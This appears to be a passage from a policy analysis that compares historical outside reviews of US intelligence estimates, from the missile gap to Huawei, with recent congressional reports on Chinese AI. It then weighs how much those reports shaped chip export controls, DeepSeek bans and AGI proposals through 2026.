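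The journalist Fred Kaplan traced the Air Force's forecast of 500 Soviet ICBMs to an earlier forecast about bombers, in a chapter that also appears in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Air Force analysts had predicted 500 Soviet bombers, partly because they thought the Soviets would need that many to hit their American targets. CIA economists then worked out from the planes' tail numbers that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten. This discredited the bomber forecast, but according to Kaplan the Air Force kept the number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs".

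In February 1960 the agencies approved a new forecast. A CIA history in the same collection compares it with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had:

| Middle of | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Most agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| 1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| 1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| 1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The main mistake American analysts made was to infer from continuing tests that the Soviets would deploy their first ICBM widely. The missile flew well, but crews could not keep it fueled for long and it needed enormous support facilities, so the Soviets deployed very few and waited for a smaller successor.

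Self-interest made the problem worse. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy gave the lowest. Thomas Lanphier, who told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests, worked for the company that made the American Atlas missile. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence and were more accurate about ICBMs, though they did poorly on shorter-range missiles.

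Satellite photographs, first taken in August 1960, did most to settle the matter. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, also reported that the Soviet ICBM force was tiny. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). By then the United States was ahead, and probably had been since 1959.

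The Hyland panel, a much less famous group of outsiders, did better than the Gaither panel. It was made up of missile engineers and officers, including Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft, who advised the CIA director. In November 1958 the panel expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests by the following July. When it met again in August 1959, there had been only 15, and it concluded that the Soviet program was moving at a "deliberate" pace. Until then, the agencies had believed it was a crash program. The panel still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962, which was far too many, but it had made a forecast it could check and revised its view when the forecast turned out to be wrong.

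The Gaither panel's best advice was sound however many missiles the Soviet Union had. The panel complained that it had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and urged the government to collect more, even at some risk. It also wanted bombers ready to take off at short notice, which would have helped against a surprise attack by aircraft as well as missiles.

### "Could" and "likely"

By 1960 officials were also arguing about whether analysts should estimate what a rival could do or what it was likely to do. A "could" estimate gives the most that the rival's technology and factories would allow, while a "likely" estimate also considers its aims, costs and other plans. In January 1960 the defense secretary, Thomas Gates, testified that there was no missile gap. He explained that the agencies were now estimating what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build.

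Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the "yardstick" had changed. He had some reason to be suspicious, since an administration can make a threat look smaller by assuming a rival has modest aims. CIA director Allen Dulles replied that the agencies had also learned more about the Soviet program. Even the new estimates were much too high.

An estimate of what a rival "could" do does not account for the chance that it will not try. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a country starts building a long-range missile now, and a 50 percent chance that it would finish within five years if it did. The country "could" have the missile in five years, but the probability that it will is 15 percent.

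"Could" estimates are still useful because some defenses take longer to build than the weapons they would have to stop, so a government that waits until an attack looks likely may be too late. But lawmakers can't decide what to fund first from a list of everything that could happen. In a footnote to the June 1961 estimate, Roger Hilsman, who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, sensibly suggested that analysts give both the largest force the Soviets could have and the force they probably had.

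### Team B

In the mid-1970s the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent private citizens, believed U.S. intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet progress in nuclear weapons. It proposed letting outsiders study the same secret files and reach their own conclusions. CIA director William Colby put the board off in 1975, but his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976.

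The experiment had three outside teams, two on technical questions and one on Soviet objectives. "Team B" now usually means the objectives team, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), those at the August meeting included Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham. Pipes also hoped to recruit Paul Nitze, who had helped write the Gaither report.

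Team B accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as American leaders did. According to a summary in the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, the team thought the agencies imagined that both sides were appalled by nuclear war and mainly wanted to prevent it. Team B believed the Soviets were preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

Some of the reasoning in the 1976 Team B report was very weak. The report found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a way to detect submarines without using sound, and suggested that this could mean they had already deployed one. By this reasoning, a lack of evidence can never count against a fear. Mike Kuiken's advice to assume that China's best AI is "behind the curtain" has the same fault.

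Soviet records later contradicted the team's main fear. Podvig (2008) found in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that American estimates had greatly overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the strength of their silos. The Soviets could not have destroyed enough American weapons in a first strike to prevent serious retaliation, and the records strongly suggest they never tried to acquire that ability.

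Team B's complaint about mirror-imaging has held up better, because Soviet leaders did see things differently from Americans, though not in the way Team B supposed. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* describes officials who felt insecure even when the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States. Nearly all said they had thought the Americans were preparing a first strike. The Soviet Union kept building the large land-based missiles that alarmed Washington because they were cheaper and Soviet geography made submarines harder to use.

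Team B still has defenders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B identified persist, such as rivalry between agencies and the habit of looking at each weapons program separately. Those may be fair criticisms of how the agencies work, but they do not make Team B's conclusions about the Soviet Union correct.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) examined how the A-B Team experiment had worked, without judging whose estimates were right. The committee considered outside review legitimate and the two technical teams useful. On technical questions, the two sides had listened to each other. But the objectives team represented only one segment of opinion, so its members' views had largely determined the result in advance.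 The team had also spent much of its time attacking old estimates when it should have been writing alternatives to the new one.

The agencies made mistakes too. They sent fairly junior analysts to debate well-known and articulate outsiders. Someone then leaked one-sided accounts to the press, and the committee could not find out who. Senator Gary Hart went further than his colleagues and called the exercise "camouflage" for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He accepted that worst-case analysis had value, but thought the CIA director should also give the president a judgement of what was likely to happen.

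### The Rumsfeld Commission

In 1995, according to a later CBS News summary, U.S. intelligence agencies estimated that no country besides the five established nuclear powers would be able to threaten American cities with ballistic missiles within 15 years. Many Republicans in Congress thought this complacent. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat*, critics mainly objected that the agencies had played down foreign help, the possible sale of complete missiles and the use of space rockets as a step toward weapons.

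Robert Gates, a former CIA director, reviewed the estimate and agreed that such a threat was unlikely to appear before 2010. According to PBS, he also found "no breach of the integrity of the intelligence process". Congress had meanwhile created a commission with access to secret information to study the threat again. The Rumsfeld Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat* (1998) lists its nine members, whom congressional leaders of both parties had nominated. They included the chairman, former defense secretary Donald Rumsfeld; Wolfowitz, who had been on Team B; and the physicist Richard Garwin, a prominent skeptic of missile defense.

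The commissioners agreed unanimously on a much shorter warning time. They wrote in July 1998 that North Korea and Iran could do major damage to the United States "within about five years of a decision" to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. They added that the United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. In testimony on the Iran Watch website, Rumsfeld said Iraq's time would also drop to about five years if international inspections ended.

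The agencies' estimate of 15 years and the Rumsfeld Commission's estimate of five differed partly because the agencies asked when a missile would probably appear, while the commission asked how soon one could. The agencies counted from 1995. The commission counted from a country's decision to build a missile, whose date nobody knew, and allowed for foreign help, hidden work and shorter test programs. Both estimates could have been right if no country made that decision for ten years.

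The Joint Chiefs of Staff were not persuaded. On 24 August their chairman, General Hugh Shelton, wrote that they were still confident in the warning the agencies could provide, according to *Missile Controversies* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. A week later North Korea fired a three-stage rocket over Japan. The rocket failed to put a satellite into orbit, but the launch made the commissioners look prescient because the third stage surprised American analysts and showed that North Korea was working on the technology for much longer ranges.

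The missiles themselves came much more slowly than the commissioners had feared:

- North Korea stopped testing long-range missiles in 1999, during talks with the United States, and resumed in 2006 with a failure. It first tested an ICBM in July 2017, 19 years after the report.
- Iran put a satellite into orbit in 2009. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency judged that it could have a usable ICBM by 2035 if it decided to build one.
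- Iraq had no such missile. Inspectors found none after the American invasion of 2003.

The 1995 forecast for the period up to 2010 was therefore right. The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?* calls the commission "spectacularly wrong" about its main premise. The commission's defenders can reply that the five years started only when a country decided to acquire long-range missiles, and that North Korea's pause in testing slowed its program. But the commissioners had written that North Korea and Iran were "even now" pursuing missiles that could threaten American territory, so readers could reasonably conclude that the five years had already begun. If they had not, the forecast had no date by which anyone could call it wrong.

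The commissioners did improve the agencies' methods. In their next major report on missile threats, in 1999, the agencies distinguished what each country could do from what it was likely to do, much as Hilsman had wanted in 1961. Some analysts objected at the time that the "could" cases would make implausible developments look more credible than they were.

### The Cox Committee

The House created a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, in June 1998. It first investigated whether American companies had helped China's missile program when they launched satellites on Chinese rockets. According to *The Cox Committee Report*, a critical assessment from Stanford University, the committee added espionage at the nuclear weapons laboratories to its inquiry in October. The committee had access to classified material and approved its report unanimously. Officials then spent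 months deciding what the public could see, and a declassified version came out on 25 May 1999.

The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear warheads. It wrote that the stolen secrets gave China "design information on thermonuclear weapons on a par with our own". John Spratt, a Democratic member of the committee, called that claim "a reach", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions* (1999). The committee itself admitted that it was hard to measure how much the thefts had helped China, "because so much is unknown".

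It had already asked the executive branch to assess the damage, and U.S. intelligence agencies published their main findings in April. In *The Intelligence Community's Damage Assessment on the Implications of China's Acquisition*, they agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and that this had probably helped it develop future weapons faster. But China had also learned from published work, contacts with foreign scientists and its own research, and the agencies could not work out how much each had contributed. They thought China had more likely used American designs to guide its own work than copied them. They did not know whether it had obtained any blueprints. Six outside experts, including former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, reviewed the assessment and agreed with it.

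China also had its own reasons to modernize. The Carnegie Endowment (1999) noted that China had been trying for well over a decade to replace its old missiles with solid-fueled ones that could better survive an attack. The committee thought China could deploy one of them, the DF-31, as early as 2002, but China deployed it around 2006. China's rapid nuclear expansion began about two decades after the report, and there is no public measure of how much the stolen designs contributed.

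The Stanford scholars thought the report contained factual errors, used inflammatory language and drew conclusions that its evidence did not support. One essay argued that the committee had misread a Chinese slogan about combining military and civilian industry. The committee took it to mean that the civilian economy existed to serve the military, while the essay linked it to converting arms factories to civilian work. A member of the Cox staff published a long rebuttal and accused the critics of making their own errors.

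The exaggeration added to a public alarm that could hurt individuals. In December 1999, federal prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory, with mishandling nuclear secrets, but they never charged him with spying for China. He spent nine months in jail before he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologized to him.

The Cox Committee was right that China had been stealing American nuclear secrets, but its case was weak on how much the thefts had helped. The claim about distillation is also weak on how much distillation has helped.

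### Huawei and ZTE

The House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, spent 11 months investigating two Chinese makers of telephone network equipment, Huawei and ZTE. Its investigators interviewed officials at both companies' headquarters in China in early 2012, and several committee members met senior executives in Hong Kong. That September, both companies testified at an open hearing. The committee's *Chairman Rogers and Ranking Member Ruppersberger Warn American Companies* describes this as the first time Chinese executives had testified before Congress.

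In *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues* (2012), Rogers and Ruppersberger, the committee's Republican chairman and senior Democrat, argued that China had the "means, opportunity, and motive" to use such companies against the United States. Their argument was about what China could do, so they concluded that the equipment "could undermine" American security. They advised U.S. companies and the government to avoid it.

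There was little public evidence that either company had spied. The House Intelligence Committee complained that both had failed to answer its questions properly. It conceded that this "does not prove wrongdoing" but still counted it against them. According to Security Magazine, the committee had also received what appeared to be internal Huawei documents, in which an employee described special services for what the employee believed was a military cyberwarfare unit. The committee put further information in a classified annex.

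Huawei replied that the committee had failed to provide "clear information or evidence" (Out-Law, *Chinese telecoms firms pose national security risk, US intelligence committee claims*). *China Cyber Threat* (Scissors and Bucci, 2012) accepted much of the report but warned Congress not to use it as an excuse for protectionism.

Some of the committee's suspicions proved correct. It had reported allegations about the companies' dealings with Iran, and in 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to illegally sending American technology there. The public record on spying is much less clear. American officials said in 2020 that Huawei could secretly access networks it had helped build, but they released no proof that it had done so. Huawei denied the claim. British inspectors who examined its equipment for years found serious security flaws, which Britain's cybersecurity agency blamed on poor engineering rather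 than the Chinese state.

In 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and a partner House committee reported on Chinese open-weight models. Their chairmen treat the 2012 report as an early warning that came true. The committees wrote that carriers, "mostly small and rural", kept buying the equipment because it was cheap and worked, until Congress had to pay for its removal. The removal shows that dependence can be expensive to undo. Congress paid for it because it believed the warning, so the removal does not prove that China used the equipment for spying.

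The warning also had more effect than the chairmen's account suggests. The largest American carriers mostly avoided Huawei, so the cost fell mainly on small companies. In 2024 officials discovered that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into several of the largest carriers. The committee was right to worry about Chinese access to American phone networks, but avoiding Huawei did not prevent that access.

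A warning about what a supplier could do can justify caution even without proof of spying. A government choosing equipment for a network it will use for 20 years must consider how the supplier might behave under pressure, and buying elsewhere, as the committee advised, was fairly cheap in 2012. But the later ban is not evidence that the spying had happened.

### Better and worse cases

The outsiders did best when they asked narrow questions that evidence could answer. Team B's technical panels helped the agencies, while its panel on Soviet objectives mostly argued with them. The Hyland panel learned from a simple count of missile tests. None of the groups reliably judged what foreign leaders wanted, and access to secret files did not fix this. This suggests that claims about censorship, security flaws or the use of particular models in Chinese AI are more reliable than claims about Beijing's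 plans.

Balanced membership has not reliably prevented exaggeration. Team B's objectives panel was one-sided and performed badly. But the Rumsfeld Commission included members with very different views on missile defense, and the Cox Committee had both Democrats and Republicans. Both bodies were unanimous, and both left readers with an exaggerated idea of the danger. One reason, at least for the Rumsfeld Commission, may be its use of the word "could." People who disagree about what North Korea will do can easily agree on what it could do, so their agreement that something could happen is weak evidence that it is likely.

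New evidence improved assessments of the Soviet Union more than new reviewers did. The Gaither panel and Team B mainly reinterpreted what the agencies had already collected, and only satellites could show how few missiles the Soviets had deployed. Congressional investigators studying Chinese AI can find new evidence themselves, as they did in 2026 at Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash.

These cases are a biased sample, so they cannot show how often outsiders are right. People remember the missile gap and Team B because the errors were dramatic and the politics bitter. Advocates of tougher policy remember Huawei because it supports their case. A panel that agreed with the agencies or corrected a technical mistake gives historians little to argue about, and few people outside the field have heard of the Hyland panel, for example.

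In all five cases the outsiders also took an alarming view, so the sample includes none who argued that a danger was smaller than officials believed. Some outsiders who argued this have been right. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the United States invaded Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons program, contrary to the American estimate of 2002.

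## How much do these reports shape policy?

Congressional reports have influenced some details of American policy on Chinese AI, but there is little evidence that they set its direction. Congress has not created the AGI program that topped the Commission's 2024 recommendations. It has acted on other proposals, such as ending duty-free entry for small parcels and removing DeepSeek from Pentagon systems, but these already had strong support. The executive branch has made the biggest decisions on chips, tightening and loosening export controls several times since early 2025.

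### How a report reaches a decision

Proposals can shape policy fastest when they are almost finished bills. In 2025 the Commission proposed that the Commerce Department review license applications for exports to China under a "policy of denial" instead of a "presumption of denial", according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A congressional aide could draft that change in an afternoon. The recommendation for an AGI program, which specified no budget, deadline or agency, would have needed far more work. Members of the Select Committee can also introduce bills themselves, though other committees decide whether those bills advance.

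Most bills never get a vote of their own, so sponsors try to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy law that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Each chamber prepares a version, and leaders negotiate the final text. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two versions for 2027 in October, when the full House had passed its bill but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's. Other committees also defend their authority over their own subjects. The Senate Banking Committee handles export controls, so its chair can hold up a chip bill that most senators would support.

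The defense act has included ideas that commissioners favored. Mike Kuiken told ChinaTalk in late 2025 that the Commission came up with the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, which restricts federal business with certain Chinese biotechnology companies. In the same interview, Leland Miller complained that Congress had not yet written limits on American investment in Chinese technology into law. Weeks later, Congress included versions of both measures in the defense act for 2026. But Kuiken gave no evidence that the BIOSECURE idea came from the Commission, and the Select Committee's leaders had introduced the House bill.

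Hearings, press coverage and briefings influence policy more slowly. Kuiken said in the panel discussion recorded by Texas National Security Review that when he was Senator Schumer's adviser, the Commission was a place he could "always reach into reliably for ideas". A senator could then tell colleagues that 12 commissioners appointed by both parties had endorsed an idea. Commissioners also take their reports to lawmakers and administration officials, as they were doing with the 2024 report when they spoke to Axios.

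The Select Committee can send a letter faster than Congress can pass a bill. It writes to companies for information and to agencies to ask for action that needs no new law. Agencies don't have to comply, but an official who ignores a letter may have to explain why at a hearing.

Reports can also shape policy when their supporters join the government. In December 2024, weeks after Jacob Helberg had defended the Commission's AGI recommendation, Trump chose him as under secretary of state for economic affairs. The Senate confirmed him in October 2025. Helberg then launched Pax Silica, an agreement with allied countries to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. He clearly remained concerned about China, but his best-known project in office was not a federal race to AGI. He had also donated heavily to Trump's campaign, so his appointment does not show that the Commission's report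 persuaded anyone.

### Telling influence from coincidence

A report can influence only decisions made after it is published, unless officials saw a draft or heard the same arguments earlier. The case that a report shaped a policy is stronger if the people who made the decision cited it, and weaker if the policy was already under way.

None of these tests is conclusive. Politicians often cite reports to support decisions they have already made, and may use an idea without saying where they found it. A policy that is under way can also stall, and a well-timed report might revive it. But together, the three tests rule out many claims that a report deserves credit for a policy.

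### The AGI program after two years

Congress's closest response to the AGI recommendation is a provision in the defense act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. It requires the Pentagon to form an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee" to study how AI might approach AGI and how the military should use and govern such systems, a kind of study the Commission had not asked for. The committee's report is due by 31 January 2027.

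The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Its more than 90 actions include faster permits for data centers, encouragement of open-weight models, tests of Chinese models and stronger enforcement of export controls. The plan does not create a program to acquire AGI. It calls for agreements that would give the Pentagon priority access to computing power in a national emergency. This resembles the Commission's proposed DX rating, but that rating would have put government orders first in peacetime too, and for a much wider range of goods.

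The Genesis Mission sounds more like what the Commission wanted. Trump's order of 24 November 2025 describes it as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order directed the Energy Department to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, and use it to train scientific models and build AI agents to test hypotheses and automate research. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show the platform working on at least one.

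| | AGI program recommendation | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Acquire AGI before China | Speed up scientific research with AI |
| Who leads | Not stated | Energy Department |
| Main means | Multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies | National laboratories, federal data and partnerships |
| Money | Congress would fund it | The order depends on money Congress provides |
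| Deadline | None | Several, starting within 60 days |

The order came a year after the Commission's report, so the report could have influenced it. But the order does not cite the Commission, and the comparison with the Manhattan Project was already circulating among Trump's advisers. The Washington Post reported in July 2024, four months before the Commission's report, that his allies had drafted an order for a series of "Manhattan Projects" in military technology. By early 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright was using the comparison for AI. The Commission probably didn't supply the idea, though it may have made the phrase more respectable.

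The Commission seems to have dropped its call for an AGI program, at least in public. USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) has 28 recommendations, and the public ones do not repeat the call, though they include a national goal of being first in quantum computing by 2030. Because the Commission put one recommendation on the technology race in a classified annex, outsiders cannot be certain that the idea disappeared. Radio Free Asia did not mention an AGI program in its summary of the 30 recommendations for 2026. In August, less than two years after proposing the AGI program, Kuiken described a national data strategy as the Commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网.

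### Small parcels: adopted, but by whom?

The 2024 report also recommended ending an exemption that let goods worth up to $800 enter the United States without duty. Chinese online sellers such as Shein and Temu relied on it heavily. This proposal succeeded almost completely:

- Trump ended the exemption for goods from China in February 2025, restored it within days because customs could not handle the parcels, and ended it again on 2 May.
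- In July 2025 Congress repealed the exemption for all countries, with effect from July 2027.
- Trump suspended it for all countries from 29 August 2025 without waiting for the repeal to take effect.

This change would very likely have happened without the Commission, though its report may have added a little pressure. Lawmakers had been introducing bills to restrict the exemption since 2022, and the Biden administration announced its own plan to narrow it two months before the report came out. Trump linked his first action to fentanyl smuggling and did not mention the report. In a simple count of recommendations adopted, the change would still rank as one of the Commission's great successes.

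Few people in Congress were calling for the federal crash program recommended for AGI, so its adoption would have been strong evidence of the commission's influence. It is hard to judge a commission by how much of its advice becomes law, because the advice Congress adopts most easily is advice it already likes, and adopting that advice is the weakest evidence of influence.

### Bans on DeepSeek

Governments began banning DeepSeek from official devices before the Select Committee published its findings in April 2025, so the report could not have caused the earliest measures against it. By mid-February, the US Navy and NASA had told staff not to use DeepSeek, and Texas, New York and Virginia had barred it from state devices. Australia and Taiwan had also banned government use of it. In Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a bill in February to keep it off federal devices.

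The No Adversarial AI Act has a much clearer connection to the report. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the two leaders who released the report, introduced the bill in the House in June 2025 with a bipartisan group. It would require a federal council to list AI made by companies in China and other hostile countries, and bar agencies from buying or using listed products, with exceptions for research and a few other purposes. Both men already agreed with the report, but it gave them evidence to show their colleagues.

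In December 2025 Congress passed a narrower ban in the defense act for 2026. The Pentagon had 30 days to begin removing AI made by DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer, from its systems, and contractors may not use it in their work for the department. This ban is the most plausible legal effect of *DeepSeek Unmasked*, since it came eight months after the report and covers the company the report investigated. But the Navy had restricted DeepSeek within days of R1's release, so Congress was partly turning existing practice into law.

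The United States still had no government-wide ban on Chinese AI in November 2026, when the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee proposed one. Their joint report also supports a push for American open-weight models, but it came too late to have prompted that push. By September, Congress had advanced a bill to promote such models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

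### Did the DeepSeek report bring about the H20 rule?

On 15 April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that it now needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China and expected to lose up to $5.5 billion as a result. The next day, the Select Committee released *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which called for tighter chip controls. Someone reading the news that week could easily have assumed a causal link between the license requirement and the report.

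The license requirement for Nvidia's H20 chips predated the committee's report on DeepSeek. According to Nvidia's filing, the government told the company about the requirement on 9 April, a week before the report's release, and said on 14 April that it would last indefinitely. Officials explained that the chips might be "used in, or diverted to, a supercomputer in China", and did not mention DeepSeek or the committee.

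The committee's leaders may still have contributed through an earlier letter. In late January, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked the national security adviser to consider restricting the H20. But Trump officials were reportedly discussing such a limit that same week, and Senators Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren made a similar request a few days later. The letter came early enough to have influenced the decision, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the other requests and discussions.

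In July 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it would grant licenses for the H20 after all. Moolenaar objected in writing to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, but in August the administration agreed to let the sales proceed in return for 15 percent of the revenue. If the April report had been an important reason for the restriction, officials would probably have answered its evidence before reversing themselves three months later. The reversal came during trade talks with Beijing, which probably mattered much more.

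### Chip policy up to December 2026

The administration then loosened export controls further, despite opposition from both bodies. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. In January, Commerce replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review, two months after the Commission had asked for a policy of denial.

Policy changed again on 19 November 2026, when a new rule from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers anywhere in the world that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. It also requires licenses for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because chips might be diverted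 from there, though many American-owned customers are exempt.

The Commission can fairly claim to have warned early about the remote-access loophole, which it described in 2024, but it is harder to credit it with the new rule. In 2025 it recommended an exception that would let Chinese customers rent controlled computing power instead of owning the chips, according to a summary by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. This approach is attractive because an American provider can cut off a renter, but the new rule restricts renting as well. The Commission's 2026 report came out on 18 November, two days after officials filed the rule, so it could have influenced the rule only if they had seen it in advance.

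Events inside the government explain the rule better. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is unusual because Commerce's own experts would normally draft it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes a struggle between the departments. It cites reports that Commerce had for months stalled action against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying Chinese customers, despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Leaks about Megaspeed's ties to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then caused a scandal, and Huang resigned at the board's request. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities to its restricted list on 23 November.

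Earlier congressional reports may have helped by giving officials who wanted a strict rule plenty of evidence to use. The Select Committee had been publishing material on chip smuggling and remote access for more than a year. But that evidence had been available while Commerce was doing little about Megaspeed.

Congress may soon write some restrictions into law. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks got his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the defense act, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. Supporters wanted the final act to include two other bills as well. The measures stood as follows in early December:

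| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | Expected in the defense act for 2027 |
| Chip Security Act | Require advanced chips to have a way of confirming where they are | Expected in the same act |
| MATCH Act | Press allies such as the Netherlands to match American limits on chipmaking equipment | Expected in the same act |
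| No Adversarial AI Act | Keep listed foreign AI out of federal agencies | No government-wide ban in place |

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported the next day, in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, that Scott's approval was the last the measures needed. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill. Even if it does, Washington could license H200 sales case by case.

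The Chip Security Act is the best example here of Congress taking up an idea from both bodies. The Select Committee's leaders helped introduce it in May 2025, a month after the DeepSeek report, and the Commission recommended chip-tracking technology that November. In another case, the Commission followed Congress. Its 2026 proposal that exporters certify they are not depriving American buyers resembles the GAIN AI Act, which the Senate approved in October 2025 and negotiators dropped two months later.

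Rhodium estimates that strict enforcement and an end to H200 licenses would double the American lead in computing power in 2027, from 6 to 12 times what Chinese companies can use. Under a more commercial policy, in which Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, the lead would shrink to between 3 and 5 times by 2030. Both scenarios depend heavily on how many chips China can make for itself.

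### How many recommendations succeed?

Nobody appears to have published a full count of how many of the Commission's recommendations become policy. The closest thing is a remark in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Repealing PNTR, Eliminating De Minimis Among China Commission Recommendations* that they are "often not acted upon". The Commission made 90 recommendations in its 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports, so the overall rate could be low even if a few prominent recommendations became policy.

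The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to improve American defenses against cyberattacks, reports a much higher rate. It made 82 recommendations in March 2020. According to the *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma and Montgomery, 2024), about 80 percent were in force or close to it by 2024, and another 12 percent were on track.

The people who did the counting had an interest in the result because they worked for CSC 2.0, the project that continued the commission's work, and Mark Montgomery had been the commission's executive director. They also counted unfinished measures and some that dealt with a problem differently than the commission had proposed. To its credit, the project also reported in October 2025 that nearly a quarter of the fully implemented recommendations had lost that status, largely because of cuts to federal cyber agencies.

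The Solarium commission probably had more influence than the US-China commission, even if its successes have been counted generously. Four of its members were sitting lawmakers, who could put its proposals into bills. It also published draft legislation, and its staff promoted the same recommendations for years. The US-China commission has no sitting lawmakers and issues a new list of recommendations every November, on subjects from pharmaceuticals to undersea cables.

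A count should also allow time for Congress to act. The House Intelligence Committee warned about Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but Congress did not bar federal agencies from buying their equipment until 2018. In 2020 and 2024, it provided the money for small carriers to replace that equipment. Anyone assessing the warning in 2014 would have judged it a failure. The November 2026 reports are only weeks old, and even the AGI recommendation could return if Congress came to believe China was about to pull ahead.

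### The language of a race

Some of the reports' effects do not appear in legislation. The AGI recommendation gave officials and companies a bipartisan document to cite when they described AI as a race with China. But that language was common well before November 2024, and OpenAI and other developers had their own reasons to use it.

In its November 2026 announcement, BIS called the hardware it was controlling "advanced super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", although these were the same kinds of AI chips it had been regulating since 2022. A lawmaker could take this to mean that superintelligence already exists. The new wording came more from the Trump administration than from the Commission, which used the term AGI.

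Randall Schriver said on the Texas panel that the Commission's members had once seemed extremely hawkish, and that it "hasn't budged an inch" since, while opinion in Washington had moved toward it. The Commission may have persuaded people, but China's military build-up, cyberattacks and trade practices would have changed many minds anyway, and Schriver did not try to separate the two effects.

### Reactions in China

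There is no clear sign that the AGI recommendation provoked a matching Chinese program, which its critics had feared. Shanghai announced its AGI program five months after the recommendation, but Beijing and Anhui had adopted similar plans earlier, and R1's success in January 2025 gave Chinese officials a more obvious reason for confidence. The national government's promise in March 2026 to "explore" paths to general AI is too mild to look like a response to an American crash program. Chinese officials may have felt little need to respond, since Congress never funded such a program.

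Beijing has publicly tried to look more cooperative than Washington. Three days after Trump published *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for AI cooperation at a conference in Shanghai and warned against letting a few countries and companies monopolize the technology. If Li was responding to the United States, he was responding to American policy in general.

Chinese officials react more sharply to bills than to reports. When senators moved to add the three chip measures to the defense act in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). This makes sense, because a bill may directly harm Chinese companies.

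The reports may also reduce the Commission's access to China. Denis Simon, the analyst quoted by 观察者网, pointed out that the Commission had spent years recommending closer scrutiny of Chinese technology policy, supply chains and scientific cooperation. That may be why commissioners did not get many of the meetings they wanted in China in July 2026. If so, the Commission's advice makes its later assessments harder to write.

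### The new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but this will not change the balance on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, because each party's leaders fill half the seats regardless of who has the majority. The Commission labeled the chapter on chips and models in its 2026 report "Part One", signaling that it will return to AI.

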